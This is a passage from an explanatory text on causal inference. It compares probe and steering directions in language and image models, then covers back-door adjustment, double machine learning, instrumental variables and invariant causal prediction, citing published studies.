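Better data and methods do not necessarily fix this. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, studied 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook. They applied double machine learning, the method that Dillon and colleagues used on the subscription data, with more than 5,000 features for each user. For outcomes close to a purchase, the median increase due to advertising was 5% in the experiments but 24% when estimated by double machine learning. For early steps such as viewing a page, the figures were 29% and 83%. Facebook selects who sees each advertisement partly by predicting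 who will respond, and even 5,000 features were not enough to adjust for that selection.

### How often observational and randomised estimates agree

These cases became well known partly because their results were surprising, so they make observational estimates seem to fail more often than they do. The job-training data described earlier show a milder disagreement. The participants came from a randomised trial, in which the programme raised annual earnings by about $1,794. Comparing the same participants with people from a general survey gave an adjusted coefficient of $1,068, which has the right sign and is compatible with the trial result within the statistical uncertainty of both estimates.

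*Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs compared with those assessed in randomized trials* (Anglemyer, Horvath and Bero, 2014) combined 14 reviews that had each compared the two kinds of study. The average ratio between their odds ratios was 1.08 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.22), so neither kind gave clearly larger effects. In 11 of the 14 reviews, the difference was not statistically significant. This is encouraging, but an average close to 1 can hide large errors in opposite directions, and a small comparison can miss a real difference.

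Many observational studies also appear after a trial has answered the question, so researchers can favour analyses that match the known answer. Hemkens, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and Ioannidis (2016), in *Agreement of treatment effects for mortality from routinely collected data and subsequent randomized trials*, avoided this by considering only observational studies published before any trial. They found 16 questions about whether a treatment reduces deaths. For five of them, the effect estimated in the later trials was in the opposite direction. On average, the observational studies made the treatments look substantially better than the trials did.

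The best agreement comes from studies that imitate a particular trial as closely as possible. Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, used insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials. For each trial, they selected patients who met entry criteria similar to the trial's, compared people starting one treatment with people starting another, and adjusted for differences between the groups. They did not fit one model to all the drugs and rank the coefficients. The correlation between the observational and randomised estimates was 0.82 across all 32 trials, 0.93 in the 16 that the records allowed them to imitate closely, and 0.53 in the other 16. Some of the trials in this last group had started treatment in hospital, where insurance records often do not show which drugs a patient receives.

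## Detecting and steering concepts inside neural networks

Researchers can intervene on a neural network far more easily than on a cell or a patient. Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers can record the activations, overwrite them with any values, and let the rest of the network run. They can run the same text with and without the change, so nothing confounds the comparison.

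To detect a concept, researchers train a probe, a linear classifier whose features are the activations at one layer. For truthfulness, they might run true and false statements through the model and fit weights that separate the two groups. To steer the model, they add a fixed number to each activation while the model generates text, and the list of these numbers is called a direction. If a truthfulness direction works, the model gives more true answers. A probe's weight vector also has one number per activation, so people often reuse it as the steering direction, which treats the probe's coefficients as a list of changes to make.

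Steering is meant to change the network's behaviour, such as the answer it gives. The probe's label is a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, and changing the activations cannot alter it. In the terms of Weichwald and colleagues, a probe is a decoding model for a stimulus-based experiment, because the activations respond to the text. Its largest weights can therefore belong to suppressors, which improve the prediction without responding to the concept. Even an activation that does respond to the concept may not influence what the model writes next.

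### Two directions from the same data

Let μ₁ be the average activation for texts with the concept and μ₀ the average for texts without it. One common steering direction is the mean difference, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀. Another is the discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score separates them better than the discriminant. In that case, logistic regression finds the same direction given enough data.

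The discriminant is a filter, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that the matching pattern is the mean difference. If a share π of the texts has the concept, the covariance of all the activations together is Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ. Multiplying the filter by this covariance gives

[Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ] Σ⁻¹Δμ = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ] Δμ

The bracket on the right is a single number, so the pattern points along Δμ. In the earlier example with two brain-recording channels, the discriminant was proportional to (1, 2), the difference between the class means was (3, 0), and the pattern was (1, 0).

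Adding a weight vector to the activations also treats a weight, which is the change in the score per unit of an activation, as a steering direction, which is a distance to move the activation. In the earlier regression of earnings on height, adding the slope to a man's height would raise it by 0.024 inches if height were measured in inches and by 1,549 miles if it were measured in miles.

The mean difference avoids this problem because it has the same units as the activations. In a two-dimensional example from *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) stretch the axis that carries the concept by a factor of 1,000. The mean difference stretches with it, but the logistic-regression weight on that axis shrinks in proportion, so the weight vector turns away from the concept.

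Neither direction accounts for how the later layers use the activations. For a small push δ, the behaviour changes by about gᵀδ, where g lists how strongly the behaviour responds to each activation. The probe's training data contain no information about g. Suppose the two channels are activations, the later layers use some combination of them, and every push has length 1.

| What the later layers use | Change from a push along the mean difference | Change from a push along the discriminant |
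|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.45 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 1 | 2.24 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.89 |

The probe would be the same in every row. The mean difference steers better if the later layers use only the channel that carries the signal. The discriminant steers better if the later layers cancel the noise, as the probe does, or use only the second channel, which carries no signal.

Pushing the activations along the discriminant is also more likely to take them outside their normal range, because the discriminant favours directions in which they vary little within a group. In the two-channel example, a push of length 1 is about 3.5 standard deviations of the ordinary variation along the discriminant, compared with about 1 along the mean difference. The later layers may respond erratically to activations that never occurred in training.

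### How close the two directions are in practice

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report the largest comparison so far in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They then copied the activations from one token of the reasoning into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the copied activations "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. For each task, they trained probes to predict this label at three layers of both models, for a total of 150 probes.

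They measured the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA (about 73 degrees) and 0.23 for Qwen (about 77 degrees). The median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99 for both models, as expected from the algebra.

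The weights were also less stable. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two versions that differed most. The median cosine similarity between those two versions was 0.82 for LLaMA's weights and 0.84 for Qwen's, but 0.99 for the patterns and mean differences. They built their steering directions from averages, citing Haufe and colleagues' argument. They did not try steering with the weights, so this comparison shows only that the directions differ.

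In other data the two directions nearly coincide. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared logistic-regression weights with mean differences for honesty and compassion in two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. For compassion, the average cosine across layers was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen. They attribute the lower Qwen figure to overlap between the honest and dishonest activations, which causes the classifier's direction to rotate away from the mean difference to separate the groups better.

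The way researchers train a probe probably matters too. Herbster and colleagues had only 50 training scenarios per concept, with one response of each kind, and averaged the activations over each whole response, which removes much of the noise that a filter would otherwise cancel. Mehrafarin and Konstas used thousands of single-token activations for each task. A stronger penalty on large weights has a similar effect to averaging. In the lorry example, a stronger ridge penalty moved the weights towards the pattern. Logistic regression behaves the same way, and with two groups of equal size and a very strong penalty, its weights point almost exactly along the mean difference. Two studies can therefore both report steering with "probe directions" but use very different vectors.

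### Where detection and steering peak

In 2023, two studies, one by Li and colleagues and one by Marks and Tegmark, found that the mean difference can steer a model better than a trained probe, as Sadeghi and Becker recount. These early comparisons did not test directions between the two, so they left open whether one of those would steer better still. They also left open whether the mean difference steered better only because it disrupted the model more.

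Sadeghi and Becker addressed both questions in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a family of directions,

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. In the two-channel example, the direction is (1, 2) at λ = 0, (1, 1) at λ = 0.15, and close to (1, 0) when λ is large. Because the scale of the activations differs enormously between models, they measured λ in multiples of τ, the average variance of an activation within a group. (With several thousand activations and fewer examples, Σ has no inverse, so the pure discriminant is not available.)

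They studied truthfulness, using questions with true and false answers, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. They measured detection on held-out texts by the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the gain in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the gain in the log-odds of positive over negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

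A stronger push usually has a larger effect but also does more damage. Sadeghi and Becker therefore scaled each direction so that it changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount. In the table, each steering effect is a multiple of the mean difference's effect. For the fifth column, they chose the best λ on one set of held-out texts and measured its effect on another.

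| Concept and model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ | Steering effect at the best λ | The same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
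| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. The best probes detected the concepts with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction that detected the concept almost perfectly had a fifth to two-thirds of the mean difference's effect on the answers. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, and the best steering direction was again closer to the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

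For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% larger steering effect than the mean difference in all three models. Much of this gain came from a mismatch between the probe's training texts, which were up to 120 words of a review, and the steering prompts, which contained only the first 24 words plus the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. For truthfulness, matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt. In Gemma, this cut the mean difference's effect by two-thirds, which is the main reason for the 1.87 in the table.

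They also tried rotating the activations towards a direction instead of adding the direction to them. With rotation, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference for truthfulness by 73% in LLaMA and 40% in Qwen, compared with 1% and 10% with addition. This comparison favoured the intermediate directions, because rotating towards them affected the test questions more strongly than the neutral sentences. In the four cases where the rotation was strong enough to compare, the best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was.

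Assuming that only the component of a push along Δμ changes the behaviour reproduces much of the pattern. A direction's effect relative to that of Δμ is then its cosine with Δμ multiplied by how many times stronger the push can be for the same side effect. Near the best probe, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the push could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. Across the family, the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. For sentiment, the prediction was too low for one intermediate direction in Qwen, with a predicted relative effect of 1.19 and a measured effect of 1.51. Some of the push at right angles to Δμ must therefore also have changed the behaviour.

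### Transferring directions between models

Two models can have matching probes for a concept but different steering directions. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between models' activations on neutral text and used them to transfer directions from one model to another. Probes and steering directions must be transferred differently, for the same reason that a change of units affects coefficients and distances differently. A steering direction is a displacement, so it is transferred by applying the map from the first model to the second. A probe computes a score from activations, so using it in the second model requires mapping that model's activations back to the first and scoring them there.

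In all 12 combinations of model pair and concept, the transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. The transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of the 12 combinations. All 12 involve the same three models, so they provide much less evidence than 12 independent tests would. The maps also fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral texts, which may explain part of the loss in steering.

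### Concept directions in image models

In image classifiers, researchers can check more directly whether a direction represents a concept, because they can add the concept to a picture. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions and measured how the activations changed, which gave them the true direction of the concept. They did the same for the brightness of hand X-rays and for body parts in computer-generated pictures of birds.

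They compared the weights of linear classifiers with patterns, which equal the mean difference for a yes/no concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, and on all three datasets, the patterns aligned better with the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine (a common linear classifier) did. The weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

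Researchers can use a concept direction to test whether a classifier relies on the concept. They calculate the share of images for which a small move along the direction would raise the score of a class. A share near one half indicates no consistent influence. In the bird pictures, a single part, such as the wing or the beak, defined each class and the other parts were random, so a working classifier had to rely on that part. With pattern-based directions, the share was as far from one half as possible in all three networks. Weight-based directions matched this result in one network but understated the influence in the other two.

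Another use of a concept direction is to remove a shortcut that a network has learned. Pahde and colleagues put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in the training data, so that the networks learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. They then retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp direction. In VGG16, using the pattern as the direction reduced the share of the prediction that an explanation method attributed to the timestamp from 62% to 26%. Using classifier weights instead, of any of the four kinds tested, reduced it to no lower than 54%.

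The pattern did not always outperform the weights. In ResNet18, it raised accuracy on images with added timestamps from 54% to 73%, while the best set of weights reached only 60%. But it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, whereas the weights hardly lowered it. For a brightness shortcut in hand X-rays, the same kind of network reached 74% accuracy on altered images with logistic-regression weights and 67% with the pattern. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals correlated with brightness may explain this exception. They also recommend classifier weights over patterns for deciding whether an image contains a concept.

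### Steering a model towards its system instructions

There are more options than a single probe or a single mean difference. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between the system prompt, which contains a developer's instructions to a model, and a user's instructions. For example, the developer may ask for JSON, a data format, while the user asks for plain text. LLaMA 3.1 8B followed the developer in only 10% of these conflicts, but its activations predicted very well which side it would follow.

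| Direction | Best accuracy in predicting whose instruction the model follows |
|---|---|
| Discriminant | 97% |
| Logistic regression | 92% |
| Mean difference | 81% |
| No activations, only the type of conflict and the wording of the prompt | 80% |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four of the conflicts. Without steering, the model followed the developer in 13.2% of its coherent responses. The discriminant separated the two outcomes best on these conflicts too, but steering with it raised that share only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four logistic-regression probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0% at the best strength. At a slightly lower strength, steering with the average gave 39.5%, while steering with each probe alone gave between 11% and 26%.

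The discriminant's failure agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's result. The success of the averaged probes is more surprising, because each probe is also a filter. Perhaps each had weights that cancelled noise specific to its own conflict, and averaging shrank these weights while keeping what the four probes had in common. A single probe trained on all the conflicts steered worse than the average, although the two pointed in similar directions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest that the conflicts with the largest differences in activations dominated the single probe.

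They did not steer with the mean difference, so it might have worked better or worse than the averaged probes. It predicted poorly, but in Sadeghi and Becker's tests the mean difference often steered well despite being a mediocre detector. Steering with the averaged probes raised compliance with the developer above 65% in six of the eight versions of the four conflicts, but the model still almost never followed the developer in the other two.

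### Steering a model towards correct answers

Some properties are easy to predict from a network's activations but hard to change by altering those activations. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes on a small model to predict whether its answer to a logic question would be correct. From the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, a probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with only 0.515 for the probability that the model assigned to its own words.

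Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights, the difference between the averages for successful and unsuccessful answers, and directions from further training. All seven changed the model's output, but none consistently made more answers correct. One method earned more reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. The tests were so small that they could have missed a modest benefit.

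Part of the explanation may be that the probe tracked the question's difficulty. On a second set of questions, simple facts about the question, combined with the model's word probabilities, predicted success about as well as the activations did. Changing the activations to resemble those for an easy question would not make a hard question easier. But difficulty cannot be all the probe tracked, because it also ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question about 74% of the time. Kirin suggests other explanations, including that the pushes were too weak and that nothing in the model's training had tied these directions to success.

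The experiment with copied activations suggests that the way to a correct answer may differ from question to question. Mehrafarin and Konstas calculated a direction for each question by subtracting half the average of its failed activations from the average of its recovering ones. They rotated the model's activations towards this direction once, just before it answered. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46% to 85% and Qwen's from 52% to 86%, above the 69% and 77% the models reached with step-by-step reasoning. Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task removed the benefit, leaving accuracy at 46% and 50%.

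These directions cannot be used for new questions, because building them requires the correct answer. Some may simply encode that answer, since Mehrafarin and Konstas selected activations that made the model produce it. Trying to predict the direction from the question alone did not change accuracy.

Models are easier to steer towards admitting ignorance. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Among questions where a model gave no correct answer in six attempts and its wrong answers varied, the share it declined to answer rose by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The increase was only 2 to 5 points when the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. In Qwen and Gemma, steering along the best detection direction worked about as well as steering along the mean difference, but in LLaMA it worked less well.

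Steering rarely turned wrong answers into right ones, even on questions that the model had answered correctly in another attempt. Steering along the mean difference corrected the answers to 11%, 3% and 3% of these questions in the three models, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random direction. Steering can apparently make a model more likely to say that it doesn't know, without giving it access to the fact.

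### When detection helps with steering

Detection still helps identify which concepts are worth trying to steer. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested mean-difference steering on 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. The effect varied between prompts and was unreliable for many behaviours. Steering was more reliable when a behaviour's positive and negative examples were further apart along the mean difference, and when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction describes the behaviour poorly.

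This is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's result. The direction that best detects a given concept is usually a poor choice for steering it. Across concepts, though, steering along the mean difference tends to be easier when that direction clearly separates examples with the concept from examples without it.

Researchers can also use a probe to decide when to steer. Herbster and colleagues instructed models to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. Two of their methods changed a token's activations only if its probe score was on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. These methods restored the desired behaviour about as well as steering every token, but did less damage to the model's general abilities. Sadeghi and Becker had mixed results when they steered only on questions that a probe had flagged as unknown. In LLaMA, this reduced the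 loss of correct answers from 7% to 2%, but also reduced the benefit by about a third.

### Testing a direction by intervention

Researchers have to test a direction by steering with it, because neither good detection nor the use of the mean difference guarantees control. They must measure the behaviour itself, since a push along a probe's weights always raises the probe's score. They must also compare the direction with random directions that have the same side effect. In the "unknown" experiment, the mean difference raised the rate of declining to answer by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, while a random push raised it by 7, 9 and 1 on the same questions.

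Automatic scoring can make harmful steering look successful. In one setting, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that 27.6% of responses appeared to follow the developer, but 98.3% of all responses were repetitive loops. In another conflict, the developer asked for the present tense and the user for the past. Strong steering made the model answer in the future tense, telling a user who had asked about saving money that nothing would work. The automatic check counted this answer as present tense because it contained few past-tense verbs.

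## Estimating the effect of changing one feature

A school that wants better exam marks, or a hospital that wants fewer deaths, usually has a fitted predictor, a list of features and enough money to change one or two of them, so it has to choose carefully. The decision-maker first has to settle whether the decision requires a causal effect, specify the action, and work out what to adjust for. They can then estimate each candidate's effect separately and weigh it against its cost. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur argue in *On the uses and abuses of regression models* that analysts too often start with the model. They want statistics teachers to start with the question, which may be descriptive, predictive or causal, because each type requires a different way of building the regression.

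### Decisions that need only a forecast

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two decisions about rain. One policymaker faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. Another sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dances cause rain, but the second needs only the chance of rain. If X₀ is the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, then the payoff changes with the decision by

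dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the decision's value at a given level of rain, Y, so calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The second term is the value that comes from changing the rain, so calculating it requires an estimate of the decision's causal effect on Y. The second term is zero for umbrellas, which don't affect the rain, and the first is zero for rain dances, which have no value except through their effect on the rain.

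Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who dies within the year. They used the lasso and 3,305 variables from American Medicare claims to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the riskiest tenth. In a simulation, giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients of median risk avoided about 10,500 futile operations and redirected $158 million a year. For this decision, it doesn't matter which of several similar variables the lasso kept, or whether any of them causes death.

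Kleinberg and colleagues still faced causal questions. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery may have caused some of them. They also checked whether the patients at highest risk of dying had the most to gain from surgery, and found that signs of need, such as doctor visits for joint pain, varied little with risk.

An accurate forecast is not enough to guide a decision that affects the outcome. Suppose doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor predicted chance of survival. More of those patients die, so the model looks accurate even if the treatment would have saved many of them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* concludes that people who monitor such models should look mainly at changes in treatment and patient outcomes, and less at accuracy. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues that,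 for automated decisions in general, introducing a prediction system amounts to a change of policy because it changes how decision-makers act.

### Saying what the intervention is

Suppose that body mass index (BMI), which is weight adjusted for height, has a large coefficient in a model that predicts early death. People can lose weight by dieting, exercising, having surgery or taking up smoking, so "lower body weight" does not specify an action. Different ways of bringing the same person to the same BMI may lead to different risks of death. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected that observational studies of obesity and mortality do not specify which interventions they are comparing.

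A made-up equation shows how large the differences can be. Let W be weight, F fitness and S smoking, and let

risk = 2W − 3F + 6S

Interventions that lower the recorded feature, W, by the same amount can have different effects on the risk. Liposuction that lowers W by one unit lowers the risk by 2. Exercise that lowers W by one unit and also raises F by one lowers the risk by 5. Taking up smoking, if it lowers W by one unit and raises S by one, increases the risk by 4.

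In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) replies that the effect of obesity is still well defined. In his framework, do(obesity = x) stands for a minimal, hypothetical change that sets obesity to x and leaves diet, exercise and everything else as they were. In the equation above, that effect is 2 per unit of W. Pearl argues that such effects are worth knowing because they carry over from one place to another. The effect of smoking on cancer is a fairly stable biological fact, while the effect of banning cigarette advertisements depends on how a society responds to advertising. He also argues that if obesity had no effect on anything people care about, nobody should buy a drug that only reduces obesity. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* adds that Hernán and Taubman's rule would stop researchers from calling high blood pressure or high cholesterol a cause.

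These are good reasons to study the effects of states such as obesity, but someone choosing what to do needs the effects of the actions, here −5, −2 and +4. Pearl's framework can also express these effects, as do(exercise) or do(diet), and he accepts that asking about them is legitimate. Trials measure the effects of actions too, since they can assign people to a diet, a drug or an operation but not to a body weight. This is why the torcetrapib trial provided little evidence about the effect of HDL alone.

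The best action may not appear in the data. In *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity*, Zoh, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out that a drug nobody has taken explains none of the variation in any outcome, however well it would work. The list of candidate actions should therefore also include suggestions from people who know how the system works.

### The back-door criterion

Imagine a school that wants to raise its pupils' exam marks. It has data on the number of shelves of books in each pupil's home, weekly hours of sleep, weekly hours of practice, skill in the subject, and the length of the journey to school. It has no data on how much the parents help. The true equations, unknown to the school, are

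books = help + noise (variance 0.25)
sleep = −journey + noise
practice = −journey + noise
skill = 2 × practice + noise
mark = 2 × help + 0.5 × sleep + 3 × skill + noise

Help, journey and the remaining noise terms are independent and have variance 1, and every variable is measured from its average. These equations combine the earlier proxy example with the example of practice and skill. In the best linear predictor, the weights are 1.6 for books, 0.5 for sleep, 3 for skill, and 0 for practice and journey. The school can't raise skill directly or move families closer, so the candidates for intervention are books, sleep and practice.

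The conditions given earlier for a coefficient to equal its feature's total effect are the linear version of Pearl's back-door criterion. A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion if it contains nothing downstream of the feature X and blocks every path between X and the outcome Y that starts with an arrow into X. Then, even if the relationships are not linear,

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

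where the sum runs over all values z. In words, compare cases that match on Z, then average the results according to how common each value of Z is in the whole population.

| Feature to change | Back-door path | Enough to adjust for | Coefficient | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | sleep ← journey → practice → skill → mark | journey, practice or skill | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Practice | practice ← journey → sleep → mark | journey or sleep | 6 | 6 |
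| Books | books ← help → mark | nothing measured | 1.6 | 0 |

Leaving out the adjustment would be a serious mistake for sleep. Pupils with short journeys both sleep more and practise more, so a regression of marks on sleep alone gives a coefficient of 3.5, seven times the true effect. Skill is a valid control for sleep, but as a mediator it would reduce the coefficient on practice from 6 to 0, so each candidate needs its own regression. (A regression on sleep and practice together would happen to give both effects correctly, but the school could know that only from the graph.)

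No set of measured variables is enough to estimate the effect of books on marks, because none blocks the path through parents' help. A graph with no arrow from books to marks assumes that the effect is zero, so a school that isn't sure of this should draw the arrow. To estimate the effect, it needs data on parents' help or a different method.

Analysts often don't know whether a variable is a confounder or a consequence. Dillon and colleagues suggest that controlling for it is usually safer, since omitting a confounder tends to produce effects that do not exist, while controlling for too much tends to hide or split real ones. For the school, following that advice would hide the largest effect on the list. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that adding controls indiscriminately can also create bias or make it worse. For example, controlling for a variable that affects only the feature removes unconfounded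 variation in the feature, so a larger share of the remaining variation is confounded. When the graph is uncertain, analysts do better to draw each plausible version and see whether the estimate changes.

### Double machine learning

Linear adjustment can fail even with the right controls. Suppose that the youngest and oldest people take a supplement more often than others and also fall ill more often, but that the supplement does nothing. Let Z be age, scaled to a standard normal distribution, and let

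X = Z² + noise
Y = Z² + noise

where both noise terms have variance 1. Age is uncorrelated with its own square, so adding Z to the regression changes nothing, and X gets a coefficient of 2/3.

Double machine learning, which found no effect of advertising in the subscription data, replaces the straight lines with any method that predicts well. The estimated effect is again the slope between the two sets of residuals. A flexible model partly memorises the noise in its own training cases, which would distort their residuals. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) explains how to guard against this by dividing the cases into groups and predicting each group with models trained on the others.

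In the supplement example, good models would learn the Z² term in both equations, and the slope would be close to zero. Small errors in the two models would have little effect on the slope, for the same reason as in double selection.

The method still needs controls that satisfy the back-door criterion, and the analyst has to choose them. Ahrens and colleagues say the method is useful only after the analyst has defined the effect and understood the assumptions that connect that effect to the data. The controls must also leave some of the feature's variation unexplained, or there is nothing to compare.

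The choice of algorithm can matter too. Ahrens and colleagues revisit a study of how the reward for a task on MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks, affects the time it takes to find a worker. The controls included the text of the task descriptions. Reasonable algorithms gave estimates different enough to change the economic conclusion. It is hard to know in advance which algorithm is best, so an estimate from a single algorithm deserves little trust.

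### Instrumental variables

If nobody has measured the confounder, an instrument can sometimes replace it. An instrument Z changes the feature X, has no common causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through X. Suppose that Y = τX + γU + e, where U is the hidden confounder. Since Z is unrelated to U and e, taking covariances with Z gives Cov(Z, Y) = τ Cov(Z, X), and so

τ = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, X)

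Dillon and colleagues suggest sending a random selection of customers an email encouraging them to try a new part of the product. Suppose 30% of the customers sent the email try it and 72% renew, compared with 10% and 70% of the others. The email raised use by 20 percentage points and renewals by 2, so using the new part raises the chance of renewal by 2/20, or 10 percentage points.

Randomising the email doesn't guarantee that it affects renewal only through the new part of the product. If the email also reminds some customers to renew, and this adds 1 point by itself, the true effect is (2 − 1)/20, or 5 points, which is half the estimate. The formula divides any such direct effect by the instrument's effect on the feature, so a weaker instrument produces a larger error. If the feature's effect differs between customers, the estimate applies only to those who tried the new part because of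 the email, assuming that the email put nobody off trying it.

The gene variants in the HDL studies are also instruments, and a variant that changes several blood fats has the same problem, because it can affect the outcome through fats other than HDL. For the school, a lottery for free books would be an instrument for books at home. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016), which introduced double machine learning, includes versions for instruments, so the two methods can be combined.

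### Invariant causal prediction

Another approach uses data from several environments, such as hospitals, countries or years. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the relationship between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when other variables change. Relationships with proxies and consequences usually shift. Their method has three steps:

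1. For every subset of the features, fit a regression in each environment and test whether the coefficients and the size of the errors are the same in all of them.
2. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
3. Report only the features that belong to every remaining subset.

In the tumour example, Y = X + noise (variance 1), and the blood marker is S = Y + noise. At one hospital, X has variance 1 and the marker's noise has variance 0.25. At a second hospital, where patients vary more and the laboratory is less precise, X has variance 4 and the marker's noise has variance 1.

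| Features in the model | Best predictor, hospital 1 | Best predictor, hospital 2 | Error variance, hospitals 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 and 5 |
| X | X | X | 1 and 1 |
| S | 0.89S | 0.83S | 0.22 and 0.83 |
| X and S | 0.2X + 0.8S | 0.5X + 0.5S | 0.2 and 0.5 |

Only the model with X alone is the same at both hospitals, so the method reports X. The marker predicts better than X at both hospitals, but its coefficient depends on the laboratory.

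The guarantee follows from the third step. At a 5% significance level, the set of true direct causes passes its test at least 95% of the time. When it passes, it is one of the remaining subsets, so no feature outside it can belong to all of them. The chance of reporting any false cause is therefore at most 5%. This bound does not require faithfulness or knowledge of what differs between the environments.

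The drawback is that the method often reports no features. If the two hospitals differed only in the precision of their laboratories, the tumours would vary equally at both, so the model with no features would also pass, and no feature would belong to every remaining subset. With a single environment, the method never reports a feature except by chance error. Bühlmann (2018) acknowledges in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* that the method is often conservative, and explains that it becomes more powerful as the environments become more varied.

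The environments must not affect the outcome directly. If the second hospital also treated tumours better, even the true causes could fail the test. Hidden confounders can also cause errors. The method is designed to find only direct causes, so in the school's data it could identify sleep and skill but not practice. Testing every subset is slow with many features, as 20 features have more than a million subsets. In the yeast experiments, the method's apparent success disappeared under fairer scoring. The method is best for narrowing down a list of possible causes when an analyst has varied environments but no reliable graph.

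### Randomised trials

A trial assigns the action itself at random, so researchers do not need a causal graph, a list of confounders or agreement about whether body weight has an effect. The trial measures the action's effect on its participants, including side effects. People elsewhere may respond differently, and a trial of supervised practice does not show what happens if a school merely tells its pupils to practise.

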